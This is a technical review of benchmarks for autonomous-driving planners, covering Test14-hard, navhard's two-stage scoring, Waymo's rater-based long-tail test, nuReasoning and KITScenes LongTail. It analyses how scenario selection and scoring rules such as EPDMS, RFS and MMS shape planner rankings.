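Centaur extends Hydra-MDP by slightly adjusting the network while the car drives, to reduce its uncertainty about which direction to take. This raised the PDMS from 90.3 to 92.6 on navtest and from 33 to 77 on navsafe's roundabouts. Some of the larger gain is probably real, but almost any change to a planner will tend to look like an improvement on that planner's worst cases, because scores there have much more room to rise than to fall.

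The human driver scores above 90 in every category, so the frames are not impossible or badly mislabelled. But some categories are too small to reveal much about differences between planners. In a category of five frames, a single frame can change the score by up to 20 points, and Centaur's 12-point deficit in yielding could come from only two of the eleven frames.

The overall scores printed with these results are unreliable because they do not match the category scores. The overall scores put Hydra-MDP ahead of LTF, by 56.5 to 53.7, but the average of the category scores, weighted by number of frames, puts LTF ahead, by about 58 to 49.

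### What the low scores consist of

A low score can mean that the planner drove badly or that something went wrong in the simulation. The developers of the interPlan benchmark checked which it was. PDM-Closed scored below 60 on 51 of Val14's 1,118 scenarios, and *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* sorts these by cause:

- 13 began with the ego vehicle off the road or too close to an obstacle.
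- In 7, an object suddenly appeared and made a collision imminent.
- In 8, the simulated cars drove dangerously, for example by running a red light.
- In 13, the planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line or leaving the road slightly in a tight turn.
- 6 involved collisions with pedestrians.
- 4 involved collisions while merging.

The first two groups are simulation failures, 20 in all. Together with the 8 cases of unrealistic traffic, they make up more than half of the low scores, and none of them measure how the planner drives. The ten collisions with pedestrians and merging cars are hard to interpret. Simulated pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so they can walk into a car that is not where the recorded car was. Simulated cars do not respond to vehicles in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge, a situation many human drivers would notice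 in time.

That leaves 13 clear planner errors, or a quarter of the cases. The audit dismisses these as unchallenging and of no particular interest. That seems too harsh, because a car that gets stuck at stop lines or cannot stay on the road in a tight turn has a serious fault. *LaWanle* is devoted to such failures. The audit also argues for its own benchmark of constructed scenarios, which created an incentive to find recorded ones unimpressive.

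They then looked for interactive lane changes, in which the car has to negotiate its way into the next lane. They checked every scenario that nuPlan labels as a lane change and on which PDM-Closed scored below 90, and found no interactive ones. In each case, the planner had got stuck in a pick-up zone or lost points for discomfort or slow progress. The human drivers changed lanes in these recordings, but the route did not require it.

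This audit covered Val14, but Test14-hard probably contains similar faults, because it uses the same 14 scenario types and its developers also used PDM-Closed's low scores to choose scenarios. The human driver's path is a useful check. Cheng and colleagues had the simulated car follow this path exactly while all other road users replayed their own recordings, and it scored 96.6 on the random set and 91.6 on the hard one. Since the simulation repeated what had really happened, the missing points must come from errors in the data, limits of the score, or rules that the human driver broke. The hard set has more than twice as many missing points. With nuPlan's standard controller, which follows a path less exactly, the score on the hard set drops to 86.0.

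Much of Test14-hard also seems only mildly hard, judging by the audit's figures. PDM-Closed scored below 60 on fewer than 5% of the Val14 scenarios, whereas Test14-hard contains the worst 20% of each type. If the two scenario pools are similar, PDM-Closed scored 60 or better on about three-quarters of Test14-hard, which is consistent with its average score of 75 in reactive traffic.

### Rival readings of Test14-hard

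Cheng and colleagues used the split to argue that learned planners can generalise better than rule-based ones. Their planner, PlanTF, imitates human driving. During training, they randomly hid the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle from PlanTF so that it could not simply continue the car's current motion. With replayed traffic, PlanTF scored 72.6 on Test14-hard, against 65.1 for PDM-Closed.

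PlanTF's lead on the hard set is weak evidence for their claim. They chose the cases on which PDM-Closed does worst, and on the random set PDM-Closed leads by almost four points. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed also leads on the hard set, by 75.2 to 61.7.

*RAD-LAD* blames the design of PDM-Closed instead, whose limits go beyond lane changes. PDM-Closed looks for its path once, at the start of the simulation, and keeps to it. If something blocks the path, or the car ends up away from it, the planner has no alternative. RAD is a rule-based planner that extends PDM-Closed in five ways:

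1. It searches the map for paths again at every time step.
2. It adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic.
3. It favours plans that end closer to the destination.
4. It adds typical manoeuvres, such as swerves, taken from recorded human driving.
5. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against the traffic direction.

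RAD, which contains no learned model, scores 80.5 on Test14-hard in reactive traffic, 5.3 points more than PDM-Closed. It also outscores PDM-Closed on Val14, so its improvement on hard cases does not come at the expense of ordinary driving. The paper concludes that many of the "hard" cases need only better manoeuvring, such as a lane change, rather than a deeper understanding of the scene.

The result only partly supports that conclusion. PDM-Closed scores 17 points lower on Test14-hard than on Val14, and RAD's changes recover about a third of that gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from simulation faults that no planner can fix, and some from situations that call for better judgement of what other people will do, but the score does not measure them separately.

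Results from the best textbook planner, which came close to PDM-Closed on Val14, support the same conclusion as those from RAD. The planner generates smooth candidate paths that vary in final lateral position, duration and final speed, and discards any that would lead to a collision. It has no language model or learned model of traffic, and it assumes that everyone else will keep a constant speed and direction. It still scores 79.3 on Test14-hard with reactive traffic and 75.3 with replayed traffic. A claim that a new planner needs sophisticated reasoning to do well on this split should therefore require a score above about 80.

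All these comparisons also depend on the simulated traffic. *nuPlan-R* reran several planners with a learned traffic model, which controls the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, while the others repeat their recorded movements. The table combines the *nuPlan-R* results with those for the two standard kinds of traffic, which come from Liu and colleagues, *Old-School Planners* and *RAD-LAD*. Diffusion Planner is a learned planner that generates its path using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

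| Planner on Test14-hard | Replayed traffic | Rule-following traffic (IDM) | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| IDM | 56.2 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 72.6 | 61.7 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 69.2 | 75.7 |
| Textbook planner | 75.3 | 79.3 | – |
| RAD | – | 80.5 | – |

With learned traffic, PlanTF is ahead of PDM-Closed again. *nuPlan-R* takes this as a sign that rule-based planners benefit from the simple behaviour of rule-following cars. This is plausible, because PDM-Closed drives with the same car-following rule that nuPlan uses for the traffic. The learned traffic also looks more lifelike by several measures. For example, its distribution of times to collision is much closer to that in the recordings.

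The scores in learned traffic, however, differ from those in replayed traffic by no more than about two points. Perhaps the learned cars behave much as real drivers did, as intended. Or they may react too little to the ego vehicle to make a difference, in which case the test is close to a replay. A planner trained to copy recorded drivers would do well either way, because it tends to be where the recorded car was. None of these papers reports results for RAD or the textbook planner in learned traffic, and this would be the most informative gap to fill.

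PDM-Closed has a lower average score than PlanTF, but it avoids serious failures about as often. *nuPlan-R* also reports how often a planner scores above zero, meaning that it causes no serious collision, stays on the road and makes some progress. PDM-Closed does this in 81% of scenarios and PlanTF in 79%. They differ much more in the share of scenarios where every main measure is above half its maximum, which is 47% for PDM-Closed and 67% for PlanTF. PlanTF's advantage in learned traffic is therefore that it drives better when nothing goes badly wrong. This is useful, but most people would expect a claim about long-tail cases to be about avoiding serious failures.

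Test14-hard is good for testing whether PDM-Closed's weaknesses have been fixed, but it is a poor basis for ranking PDM-Closed against other kinds of planner, because both the choice of scenarios and the traffic's behavior can reverse the order.

### Selecting for interaction instead

One way to avoid the selection effect is to choose scenes by what happens in the recording. Liu and colleagues did this with Test14-Inter, a set of 1,340 nuPlan scenes filtered for interaction between road users. On this set, PDM-Closed has a PDMS of 83.3, PlanTF 87.1 and the human driver 95.0. Because the scenes were not selected for PDM-Closed's failures, PlanTF's lead is somewhat better evidence for learned planners than the Test14-hard results are. But UrbanDriver, another learned planner, also beats PDM-Closed here, with 85.4, although it is far behind on both Test14-random and Test14-hard. The use of a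 different metric may therefore explain part of the change in ranking.

Interactive1k gives a clearer reversal. Distelzweig and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with a planner trained by trial and error, in simulations where copies of it controlled all the cars. Against rule-following traffic, the results out of 100 were:

| Planner | Random1k | Interactive1k |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 63.7 | 24.0 |
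| Trial-and-error planner | 58.8 | 46.7 |
| Combination of the two | 65.8 | 48.5 |

PDM-Closed also beat the trial-and-error planner on Random1k and lost to it on Interactive1k with each of seven other kinds of traffic, including replayed, aggressive and cautious drivers. This result is therefore more robust than the ranking on Test14-hard, which changes with the traffic.

A formula that does not use planners' scores can still favour one planner. The factor λ fills Interactive1k with drives that need a lane change or a turn, and PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. The benchmark also gives a score of zero to any drive that does not reach its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road, and the trial-and-error planner's training rewarded or punished the same three things. On Val14, where smooth and orderly driving counts for more, the same kind of planner scores 67, which is 25 points below PDM-Closed.

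The simulator also does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs. Cars at a busy junction must work out who goes first, which may reward pushy driving more than a real junction would. The planner also performs better among familiar drivers. On Interactive1k it scores 59.5 when copies of itself drive the other cars, but only 38.8 when those cars replay their recordings. Longer training did not solve this. Throughout training, the planner's collision rate was close to zero among copies of itself and about ten times as high among rule-following cars.

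### Navhard and two-stage scoring

Test14-hard and Interactive1k let the planner drive for several seconds, but they work only for object-level planners. An end-to-end planner needs new camera images whenever it leaves the recorded path, and generating them during the test takes a lot of computing. Cao and colleagues instead render a set of images in advance, as part of a two-stage method they call pseudo-simulation.

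In the first stage, the planner receives the real camera images and plans the next four seconds of driving. The benchmark simulates this plan, with other vehicles reacting according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and records the score and the car's final position.

The second stage starts four seconds later, from positions around where the human driver was by then. Cao and colleagues place these positions every half metre to the side, up to two metres, and every five metres along the road. Along the road, they range from the shortest distance in which the car could have stopped to the farthest point it could have reached. For a car that starts at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s², this is from 12.5 m to 72 m. They then remove positions that are already off the road, in collision or otherwise against the rules, which leaves about 12 per scene. From each remaining position,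 the planner gets rendered images and makes another four-second plan.

The combined score gives most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's own first plan ended:

score = s₁ × Σ ŵᵢ sᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the first-stage score, sᵢ is the score from position i, and dᵢ is the distance between that position and the end of the first plan. The weights ŵᵢ are the wᵢ scaled to add up to 1, and σ² is 0.1. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.1 m from one position and 0.4 m from another, with no others nearby, so the scaled weights are 0.68 and 0.32. If the planner scores 0.8 from the nearer position and 0 from the other because it causes a crash, the second-stage score is 0.54 and the combined score is 0.49.

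The weights fall quickly with distance. If the distances are in metres, as in this example, a position half a metre away has a raw weight of 0.29 and one a metre away has less than 0.01. In practice, the nearest one or two positions determine the second-stage result. Since the positions are five metres apart along the road, the nearest one may be up to 2.5 m ahead of or behind where the planner would have been.

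Each plan in either stage gets an EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's original score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

NC, DAC, EP and TTC cover the same things as in the PDMS: at-fault collisions, the drivable area, progress and time to collision. The other terms are new:

- DDC (driving direction compliance) is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against the traffic direction.
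- TLC (traffic light compliance) is 0 if the car runs a red light and 1 otherwise.
- LK (lane keeping) is 1 if the car keeps properly to its lane and 0 otherwise.
- HC (history comfort) is 1 if the plan follows on smoothly from the car's earlier motion.
- EC (extended comfort) is 1 if successive plans fit together smoothly.

If a plan's progress is 0.8 and its only other fault is poor lane keeping, it scores (4 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16, or 0.81.

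The benchmark does not penalise a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. A planner can therefore cross into the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle, if the human did, without losing points. The rule also cancels many labelling errors, but, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves planners unpenalised when they repeat the human driver's real mistakes.

Across 83 planners, the method's two-stage scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8). A single stage gave an R² of 0.7. The method needs only 13 plans per scene on average, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop drive.

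This is a good result for a test that takes little compute, but it has limits. All 83 were object-level planners, so the comparison did not involve the rendered images. Many were variants of the same few designs, ranging from constant-speed planners to versions of PDM-Closed, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among the top few planners on a leaderboard. The comparison also left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support them. The closed-loop scores also come from a simulator, and Cao and colleagues say they have not shown a correlation with driving on real roads.

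A separate test with LTF checked the rendered images. Replacing the real first-stage images with rendered ones from the same positions lowered LTF's score only from 62.3 to 61.0. From the shifted second-stage positions, LTF scored 44.2, although it recognised the road and the vehicles almost as well there. So the unfamiliar positions lowered the score much more than flaws in the images did.

These figures also help explain why navhard scores are so low. LTF has a PDMS of about 84 on navtest. On navhard's harder scenes, with the stricter score, it gets 62 in the first stage. The shifted positions lower its score to 44 in the second stage, and multiplying the two stages scene by scene gives a final score of 25.1. A planner that scored 71 in both stages of every scene would get about 50.

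On the navhard leaderboard as of March 2026, a car that holds its speed and heading scored 11.4. The best planners without access to the true positions of road users were DrivoR (54.5), SimScale (53.2) and GuideFlow (51.5). PDM-Closed, which has that access, was first with 56.6, but it does badly on Test14-hard, a split made from scenarios where it failed.

More recently, *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 50.6 for a planner that runs a small program to work out how the car would move under each candidate plan. The planner's PDMS on navtest is 93.6, within about a point of the human driver's. Its EPDMS on navtest is 92.1, but this is a single-stage score and is not comparable with navhard results. For this reason, Cao and colleagues discourage reporting navtest EPDMS as a NAVSIM version 2 score.

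The separate measures are more informative than the totals. DrivoR scores 99.1 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the first stage and 92.3 in the second, so it causes far more crashes when it starts slightly off the human driver's path. PDM-Closed gets full marks for progress in both stages but loses many of its points on extended comfort, where it scores only 36 and 30 because its successive plans often do not fit together smoothly. The two planners' totals are only two points apart, although a passenger would much prefer discomfort to a collision.

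## Rare events mined from fleet logs and rated by people

A hard split can contain only events from the original recordings, and nuPlan's recordings include few very rare ones. A company with a large fleet can search much more driving data. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, searched millions of miles of its logs for unusual situations and had people judge how a car should handle them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting test for end-to-end planners, which has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

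The planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a command to go left, right or straight. It then plans the next five seconds. The test is open-loop because realistic camera simulation would have required too much computing power.

### From 6.4 million miles to 4,021 segments

Waymo's software labels its logs with a map and with the positions, tracks and predicted paths of other road users. Xu and colleagues wrote search rules based on these labels and sorted the results into 11 categories:

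- construction, such as a closed road or a uniformed person directing traffic
- intersections, such as a turn with a poor view or a driver running a red light
- pedestrians, such as someone stepping out from a hidden spot
- cyclists, such as a rider losing control
- cut-ins by other vehicles
- multi-lane manoeuvres, such as getting round a blocked vehicle
- single-lane manoeuvres, such as passing an open car door in a narrow street
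- foreign object debris, which includes animals, furniture and flooded roads
- special vehicles, such as a fire engine across the road
- spotlight, a hand-picked set that Google's language model Gemini helped to find by searching for unusual objects
- others

In a case study on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People reviewed these and kept about 30%, which is roughly one mile in 3,100, or 0.03%, of the original total. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, which looks like an error because the mining figures support 0.03%.

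One mile in 3,100 is not extremely rare, since someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. The events may be even more frequent, because a 20-second segment at 30 mph covers only a sixth of a mile. If Waymo counted only the miles inside the segments, its cars met an event about every 500 miles. The 0.03% also covers all the categories together, and no single kind of event had to be that rare to be included. A cyclist falling over in front of the car is surely much rarer than an awkward merge.

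The rules depend on Waymo's own perception software, so they couldn't pick out a scene because of an object the software missed. Gemini's search may have caught some of these scenes, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many.

### Critical moments and rated paths

Raters first watch the whole segment and decide what the car should do. They then choose the critical moment, when the planner has to make its plan. Under the instructions, this should be the earliest frame in which the event is visible, but the recorded car should also have already started to react, for example by braking.

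Xu and colleagues say this avoids a bias from the car's motion history. It may create another, because the planner also receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. If the car is already slowing down, the planner has a strong hint that it should brake. The test is therefore better at measuring how a planner continues a response than whether it would have detected the event in time.

A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths from the critical moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes a varied selection, usually fewer than 12, to the raters. The raters choose three, including at least one good one, and grade each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when a path has several faults.

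Under a literal reading of this rubric, a path whose only fault is a collision gets 8, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a safe path. Raters were presumably stricter in practice. They could also see what the other road users did next, which a planner cannot.

### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) depends on how close a plan comes to one of the three rated paths after 3 and 5 seconds. Around each path's position at these times is a rectangle called the trust region. A plan inside the rectangle gets the path's full rating r, and a plan outside it gets less:

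score = r × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), with m = max(Δlong / τlong, Δlat / τlat)

Here Δlong and Δlat are the plan's distances from the rated path, measured along it and across it, and τlong and τlat are the limits of the trust region. At twice the limit, the score is a tenth of the rating. For a path that starts at 11 m/s or more, the limits are:

| Time | To either side | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
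| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

At lower speeds the limits shrink steadily, reaching half these values at 1.4 m/s. The benchmark takes the highest of the three scores at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4. The final RFS is the mean of the 11 category averages, so all categories count equally, whatever their size.

Suppose a car is going at 11 m/s or more and its plan stays 1.5 m to the side of a path rated 10, with no other rated path nearby. At three seconds, m is 1.5 and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.16. At five seconds, 1.5 m is within the wider limit, so the plan scores 10. The average is 6.58, so the floor of 4 has no effect. If the benchmark applied the floor before averaging, the 3.16 would become 4 and the average would be 7.

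The trust regions allow large differences in position along the direction of travel. Waymo attributes this to the difficulty of judging depth from camera images, but the allowance does not depend on what is on the road. For example, a path rated 10 might brake from 11 m/s at 2.75 m/s² and stop after 22 m, three metres short of a pedestrian. A plan that brakes from the same speed at only 2.1 m/s² would be 2.9 m further along at three seconds and 6.8 m at five. Both positions are inside the trust region, so the plan would also get 10, although it would hit the pedestrian at 4 m/s.

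The floor of 4 hides how bad the worst plans are. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, all three rated paths turn left and the planner turns right. In another, the planner drives fast between a path that keeps its lane and one that changes lanes. Both plans get 4, as would a plan that drove into a crowd. A sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths would also get 4, which is probably a reason to have a floor. But a planner that scores 9 in 80% of cases and 4 in the rest averages 8, the same as one that scores 8 every time.

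Waymo's challenge page describes a slightly different rule. It matches each plan to the closest rated path instead of the one that gives the highest score, and it applies the floor only to plans outside the trust regions. Under that rule, a plan that follows a path rated 2 gets 2, while a plan far from every rated path gets 4, so a planner could gain points by moving well away from a low-rated path.

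### What planners scored

Poutine won the 2025 challenge with an RFS of 7.986. According to *Poutine* (2025), it is a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Its developers trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's long-tail segments, then tuned it on fewer than 500 rated frames from the validation set. The other 2025 submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.543 and 7.779. The lowest of these scores came from a small network that predicts the path directly from three cameras.

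Poutine's tuning used the RFS itself as the reward. AutoVLA, a similar model rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored only 7.556. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward-based tuning works best when the reward matches the test. They are probably right, but the two models also had different training data, and a higher score from tuning on the RFS may partly reflect a better fit to the scoring rule.

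Across 19 submissions, RFS was only mildly related to average distance error, the mean distance between the plan and the best-rated path. In an extreme case, *FROST-Drive* (2026) trained its planner on a version of the RFS, and the planner scored 7.856. Over the first three seconds, its plans were on average 2.54 m from the best-rated path, compared with 1.17 to 1.44 m for the five other planners in the paper's comparison.

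Some divergence is desirable, because the RFS is meant to credit reasonable alternatives. But FROST-Drive may also have learned to take advantage of the wide trust regions. The two averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Waymo is holding no formal challenges in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but the leaderboard still accepts entries. The best published score is 8.135, from Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* They used Alpamayo 1.5, a planner that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. They left the planner unchanged and trained a small controller to set how strongly the reasoning influences the path. The other results in the table come from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*.

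| Planner | RFS | Distance error over 5 s | RFS, construction | RFS, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | 8.135 | – | – | – |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 2.68 m | 8.77 | 7.85 |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 2.66 m | 8.60 | 7.89 |
| RAP | 8.043 | 2.65 m | 8.69 | 7.76 |
| NTR | 7.998 | 2.76 m | 8.95 | 7.81 |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.74 m | 8.36 | 7.83 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m | 8.25 | 7.72 |
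| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.96 m | 7.96 | 7.32 |

The best score has risen by only 0.15 since Poutine. The gap between first and second place, 0.025, is too small to mean much. If scores for single scenes have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10, the average over the 1,505 test scenes has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparisons between planners are somewhat more precise because they all face the same scenes, but probably not precise enough to rank the top planners reliably.

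Scores may also have little room left to improve. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation set, which its developers say nearly matches the score of Waymo's recorded driving. The leading planners thus score about as well as the recorded driver, but given the floor and the wide trust regions, this is weak evidence that they would handle the same events as well on the road.

Sun and colleagues score four of the categories separately. All ten planners they compare score highest on construction and lowest on cyclists. The construction result is surprising, since Ghosh and colleagues describe work zones as a persistent failure mode for commercial systems. Perhaps the cones leave only one sensible path for the next five seconds, and the hard part of a work zone comes before or after those five seconds.

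### Two more datasets from recorded driving

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset from the logs of the self-driving company Motional. According to *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026), its 20,000 clips total 105 hours, selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. Motional thus kept about 1% of its driving time, compared with 0.03% of the miles in Waymo's case study, so a typical Motional clip is probably less unusual than a typical Waymo one.

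Huang and colleagues began with more than 100,000 candidate clips from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip from 1 to 10 based on its front-camera images. It was instructed to give a high score only if something unusual had clearly changed what the ego vehicle did, for example by making it brake, wait or change lanes. Human experts then checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them.

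This rule removes harmless oddities, but it relies on the recorded driver's reaction. If a driver overlooks a child at the kerb and nothing happens, the clip should get a low score under these instructions, even though a careful driver would have slowed down.

About 81% of the clips are only moderately difficult. They score 5 or 6, which means the car had to adjust but was not close to a conflict. Only 0.4% score 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards. That is about 80 clips in the whole dataset and about four of the 1,000 clips in the test set, which has the same mix.

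The nuReasoning planning score (NPS) resembles the PDMS, but half of its weighted average depends on similarity to the recorded human path:

NPS = NC × DA × (0.3 EP + 0.2 Comf + 0.5 HL)

HL stands for human-likeness. The other terms cover at-fault collisions, the drivable area, progress and comfort, as in the PDMS. The planner makes a single five-second plan in replayed traffic. Huang and colleagues trained their own planner, nuVLA, both with and without written explanations of the scenes and decisions.

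| Planner | Trained on nuReasoning | NC | HL | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuVLA with explanations | Yes | 96.25 | 62.18 | 73.09 |
| nuVLA without explanations | Yes | 94.87 | 55.22 | 64.98 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 90.92 | 49.89 | 59.05 |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 90.22 | 51.96 | 57.86 |
| UniAD | Yes | 88.87 | 48.80 | 55.65 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | No | 90.26 | 33.79 | 50.45 |

Alpamayo 1.5 comes last here, though with Seo and Joa's controller it leads the published results on Waymo's test. It avoids collisions as well as DiffusionDrive does, and almost all of the seven-point gap between their scores comes from human-likeness. Huang and colleagues take the low score as a sign that existing models are hard to transfer to long-tail scenarios, but a planner that wasn't trained on Motional's drivers will drive less like them, and that doesn't necessarily make it less safe.

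Training on long-tail clips did not make nuVLA better at ordinary driving. It scored 72.7 on navtest, while a version trained on NAVSIM's own data scored 82.0. The NAVSIM version scored only 52.6 on nuReasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in cameras and scoring may explain part of both gaps.

KITScenes LongTail is much smaller, with 1,000 nine-second scenarios from south-west Germany. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected it over two years. They chose routes with many construction zones and intersections, and looked for road closures, accidents and bad weather. To find more long-tail scenarios, they compared their recordings with nuScenes and selected whatever fell outside its most common 80%. Driving at night counts as long-tail by that standard because 88% of nuScenes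 scenes are from daytime. Overtaking at over 100 km/h also counts, although it would be routine on a motorway.

Their multi-maneuver score (MMS) compares each plan with three reference paths per scenario. Unlike the RFS, it can include an explicit path for a crash. The number of points depends on which reference the plan most resembles:

| Closest reference | Points |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
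| The same path, 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| A reasonable path that ignores the instruction, such as turning left instead of right | 4 |
| No match | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. A plan that nearly matches one of the first three kinds of path earns part of that path's points, but never less than a plan with no match. A plan that doesn't fit the car's current motion gets zero.

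Wagner and colleagues tested seven driving models, none of which they had trained on this dataset:

| Planner | Writes out reasoning | Mean MMS | Median MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.5 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.5 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.5 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.5 |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.5 |

Wagner and colleagues infer from the average score of around 4 for most reasoning models that the typical plan is safe but ignores the instruction. The medians suggest a different explanation. A plan that matches no reference path scores 3.5, the same as the median, so even Alpamayo 2 may often produce plans that the score cannot classify. A planner that scored 9 a quarter of the time and 3.5 otherwise would average 4.9 without ever producing a plan that was safe but ignored the instruction.

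They also conclude that reasoning models generalise better to long-tail cases. Three of the four reasoning models do, but AutoVLA scores below two planners that do no reasoning. The Alpamayo models' lead also doesn't come from their written reasoning. When Wagner and colleagues hid this text from the part of Alpamayo 2 that produces the path, its score was practically unchanged at 5.10.

Huang and colleagues similarly found that training on explanations helped nuVLA, but having it write out its reasoning before each plan did not. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while a comparable version that produced the path directly scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. These two datasets provide little support for claims that a planner must reason in words while driving to handle rare events.

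### Rarity judged by a language model

To show that their scenes are rarer than those in other datasets, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the rarity of scenes from several test sets from 0 to 100, based on front-camera images. Waymo's scenes scored higher throughout, and the top tenth averaged about 93. But Gemini has no record of how often events happen on the road, so its scores reflect only how unusual a scene looks. They may give too much weight to strange objects and too little to rare behaviour by ordinary cars. Gemini also helped to choose the spotlight scenes, so some of them may score highly simply because the same model was used to select them.

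Waymo's mileage count is the better measure of rarity because it comes from real driving and from people who rejected 70% of what the automatic search had found. It still depends on what those people considered long-tail, but not on Gemini's estimates of how often events happen.

nuReasoning also relies on human review, but this can catch only the clips that Gemini wrongly selected. If the 20,000 clips are the 82% that experts confirmed, then about 24,500 passed Gemini's cut-off. The experts never saw the other 75,000 or more, so nobody knows how many good long-tail cases Gemini missed. They were also checking a judgement that Gemini had already made, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch. Huang and colleagues warn that human checks cannot fully remove the model's biases.

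### Ratings that stand in for outcomes

A rating is a person's opinion about what would have happened if the car had taken a certain path. Waymo's designers argue that people can judge scenes that automatic scores cannot. The PDMS, for instance, requires the exact position of every obstacle, which is impractical for a flock of birds. It also penalises a car for leaving the road even when that is the only way to avoid a crash.

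The supplement to *WOD-E2E* also describes a test of the ratings in simulation. The designers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and scored each drive for collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar measures. The RFS picked the same best path as the simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for distance error. The designers conclude that the RFS is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety.

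That claim goes too far, because the experiment didn't test the trust regions or the floor, which cause the most obvious problems. The car followed the rated paths themselves, whereas a planner's own plan is scored by its distance from those paths. The experiment does show that raters usually prefer the path that also does best in simulation. But the simulation relied on automatic measures much like those the designers consider unsuitable for long-tail scenes, so the agreement may be least informative in the scenes that most need human judgement.

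Wagner and colleagues also checked their own score more directly. They labelled reference paths for drives by the planner SimLingo in CARLA, then compared the MMS with CARLA's closed-loop driving score. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for distance error (negative because a larger error is worse). The MMS thus accounts for about 35% of the variation in the driving score, and distance error for about 20%. The MMS still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the result comes from one planner in one simulator.

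### Only what the fleet met and survived

Even a very large log misses most kinds of rare events. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a 47% chance of appearing in 6.4 million miles, and one that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 6% chance. Motional's 10,000 hours amount to perhaps 250,000 miles at city speeds, so its logs should contain even fewer of the rarest events.

Most of the recorded events also ended well, often because the driver had been careful beforehand. If the driver slows down early on a street full of parked cars, a child who runs out is still 20 m away at the critical moment. A planner that would have approached faster starts the test from the same position, so the test can't penalise it for its approach speed, although that speed may decide whether the child gets hurt.

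All three datasets include hypothetical bad choices to make up for the missing bad outcomes. Waymo's raters grade poor paths alongside good ones, nuReasoning labels actions that would have been unsafe, and Wagner and colleagues drew crash paths by hand. These additions let a score distinguish better from worse choices in situations the fleet encountered, but they don't cover situations it never encountered. Waymo's requirement of at least one good path per scene also excludes scenes where every available choice is bad.

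## Scenarios constructed by editing recordings or scripting a simulator

When a situation is too rare to turn up in recordings, researchers can construct it by adding objects such as a crashed car or traffic cones to a recorded scene, or by scripting the whole scene in a simulator. They can make as many of these scenes as they want, and nobody gets hurt if the planner fails. But they have to decide where the crashed car goes, how other drivers behave and what counts as success, and a planner's score can depend heavily on those decisions.

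### How interPlan edits recordings

interPlan is a closed-loop test for object-level planners, with 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* describes how its developers made them from nuPlan recordings. They kept the real road and the ego vehicle's starting state, and then changed the scene in one of these ways:

- Construction zone: traffic cones block the lane.
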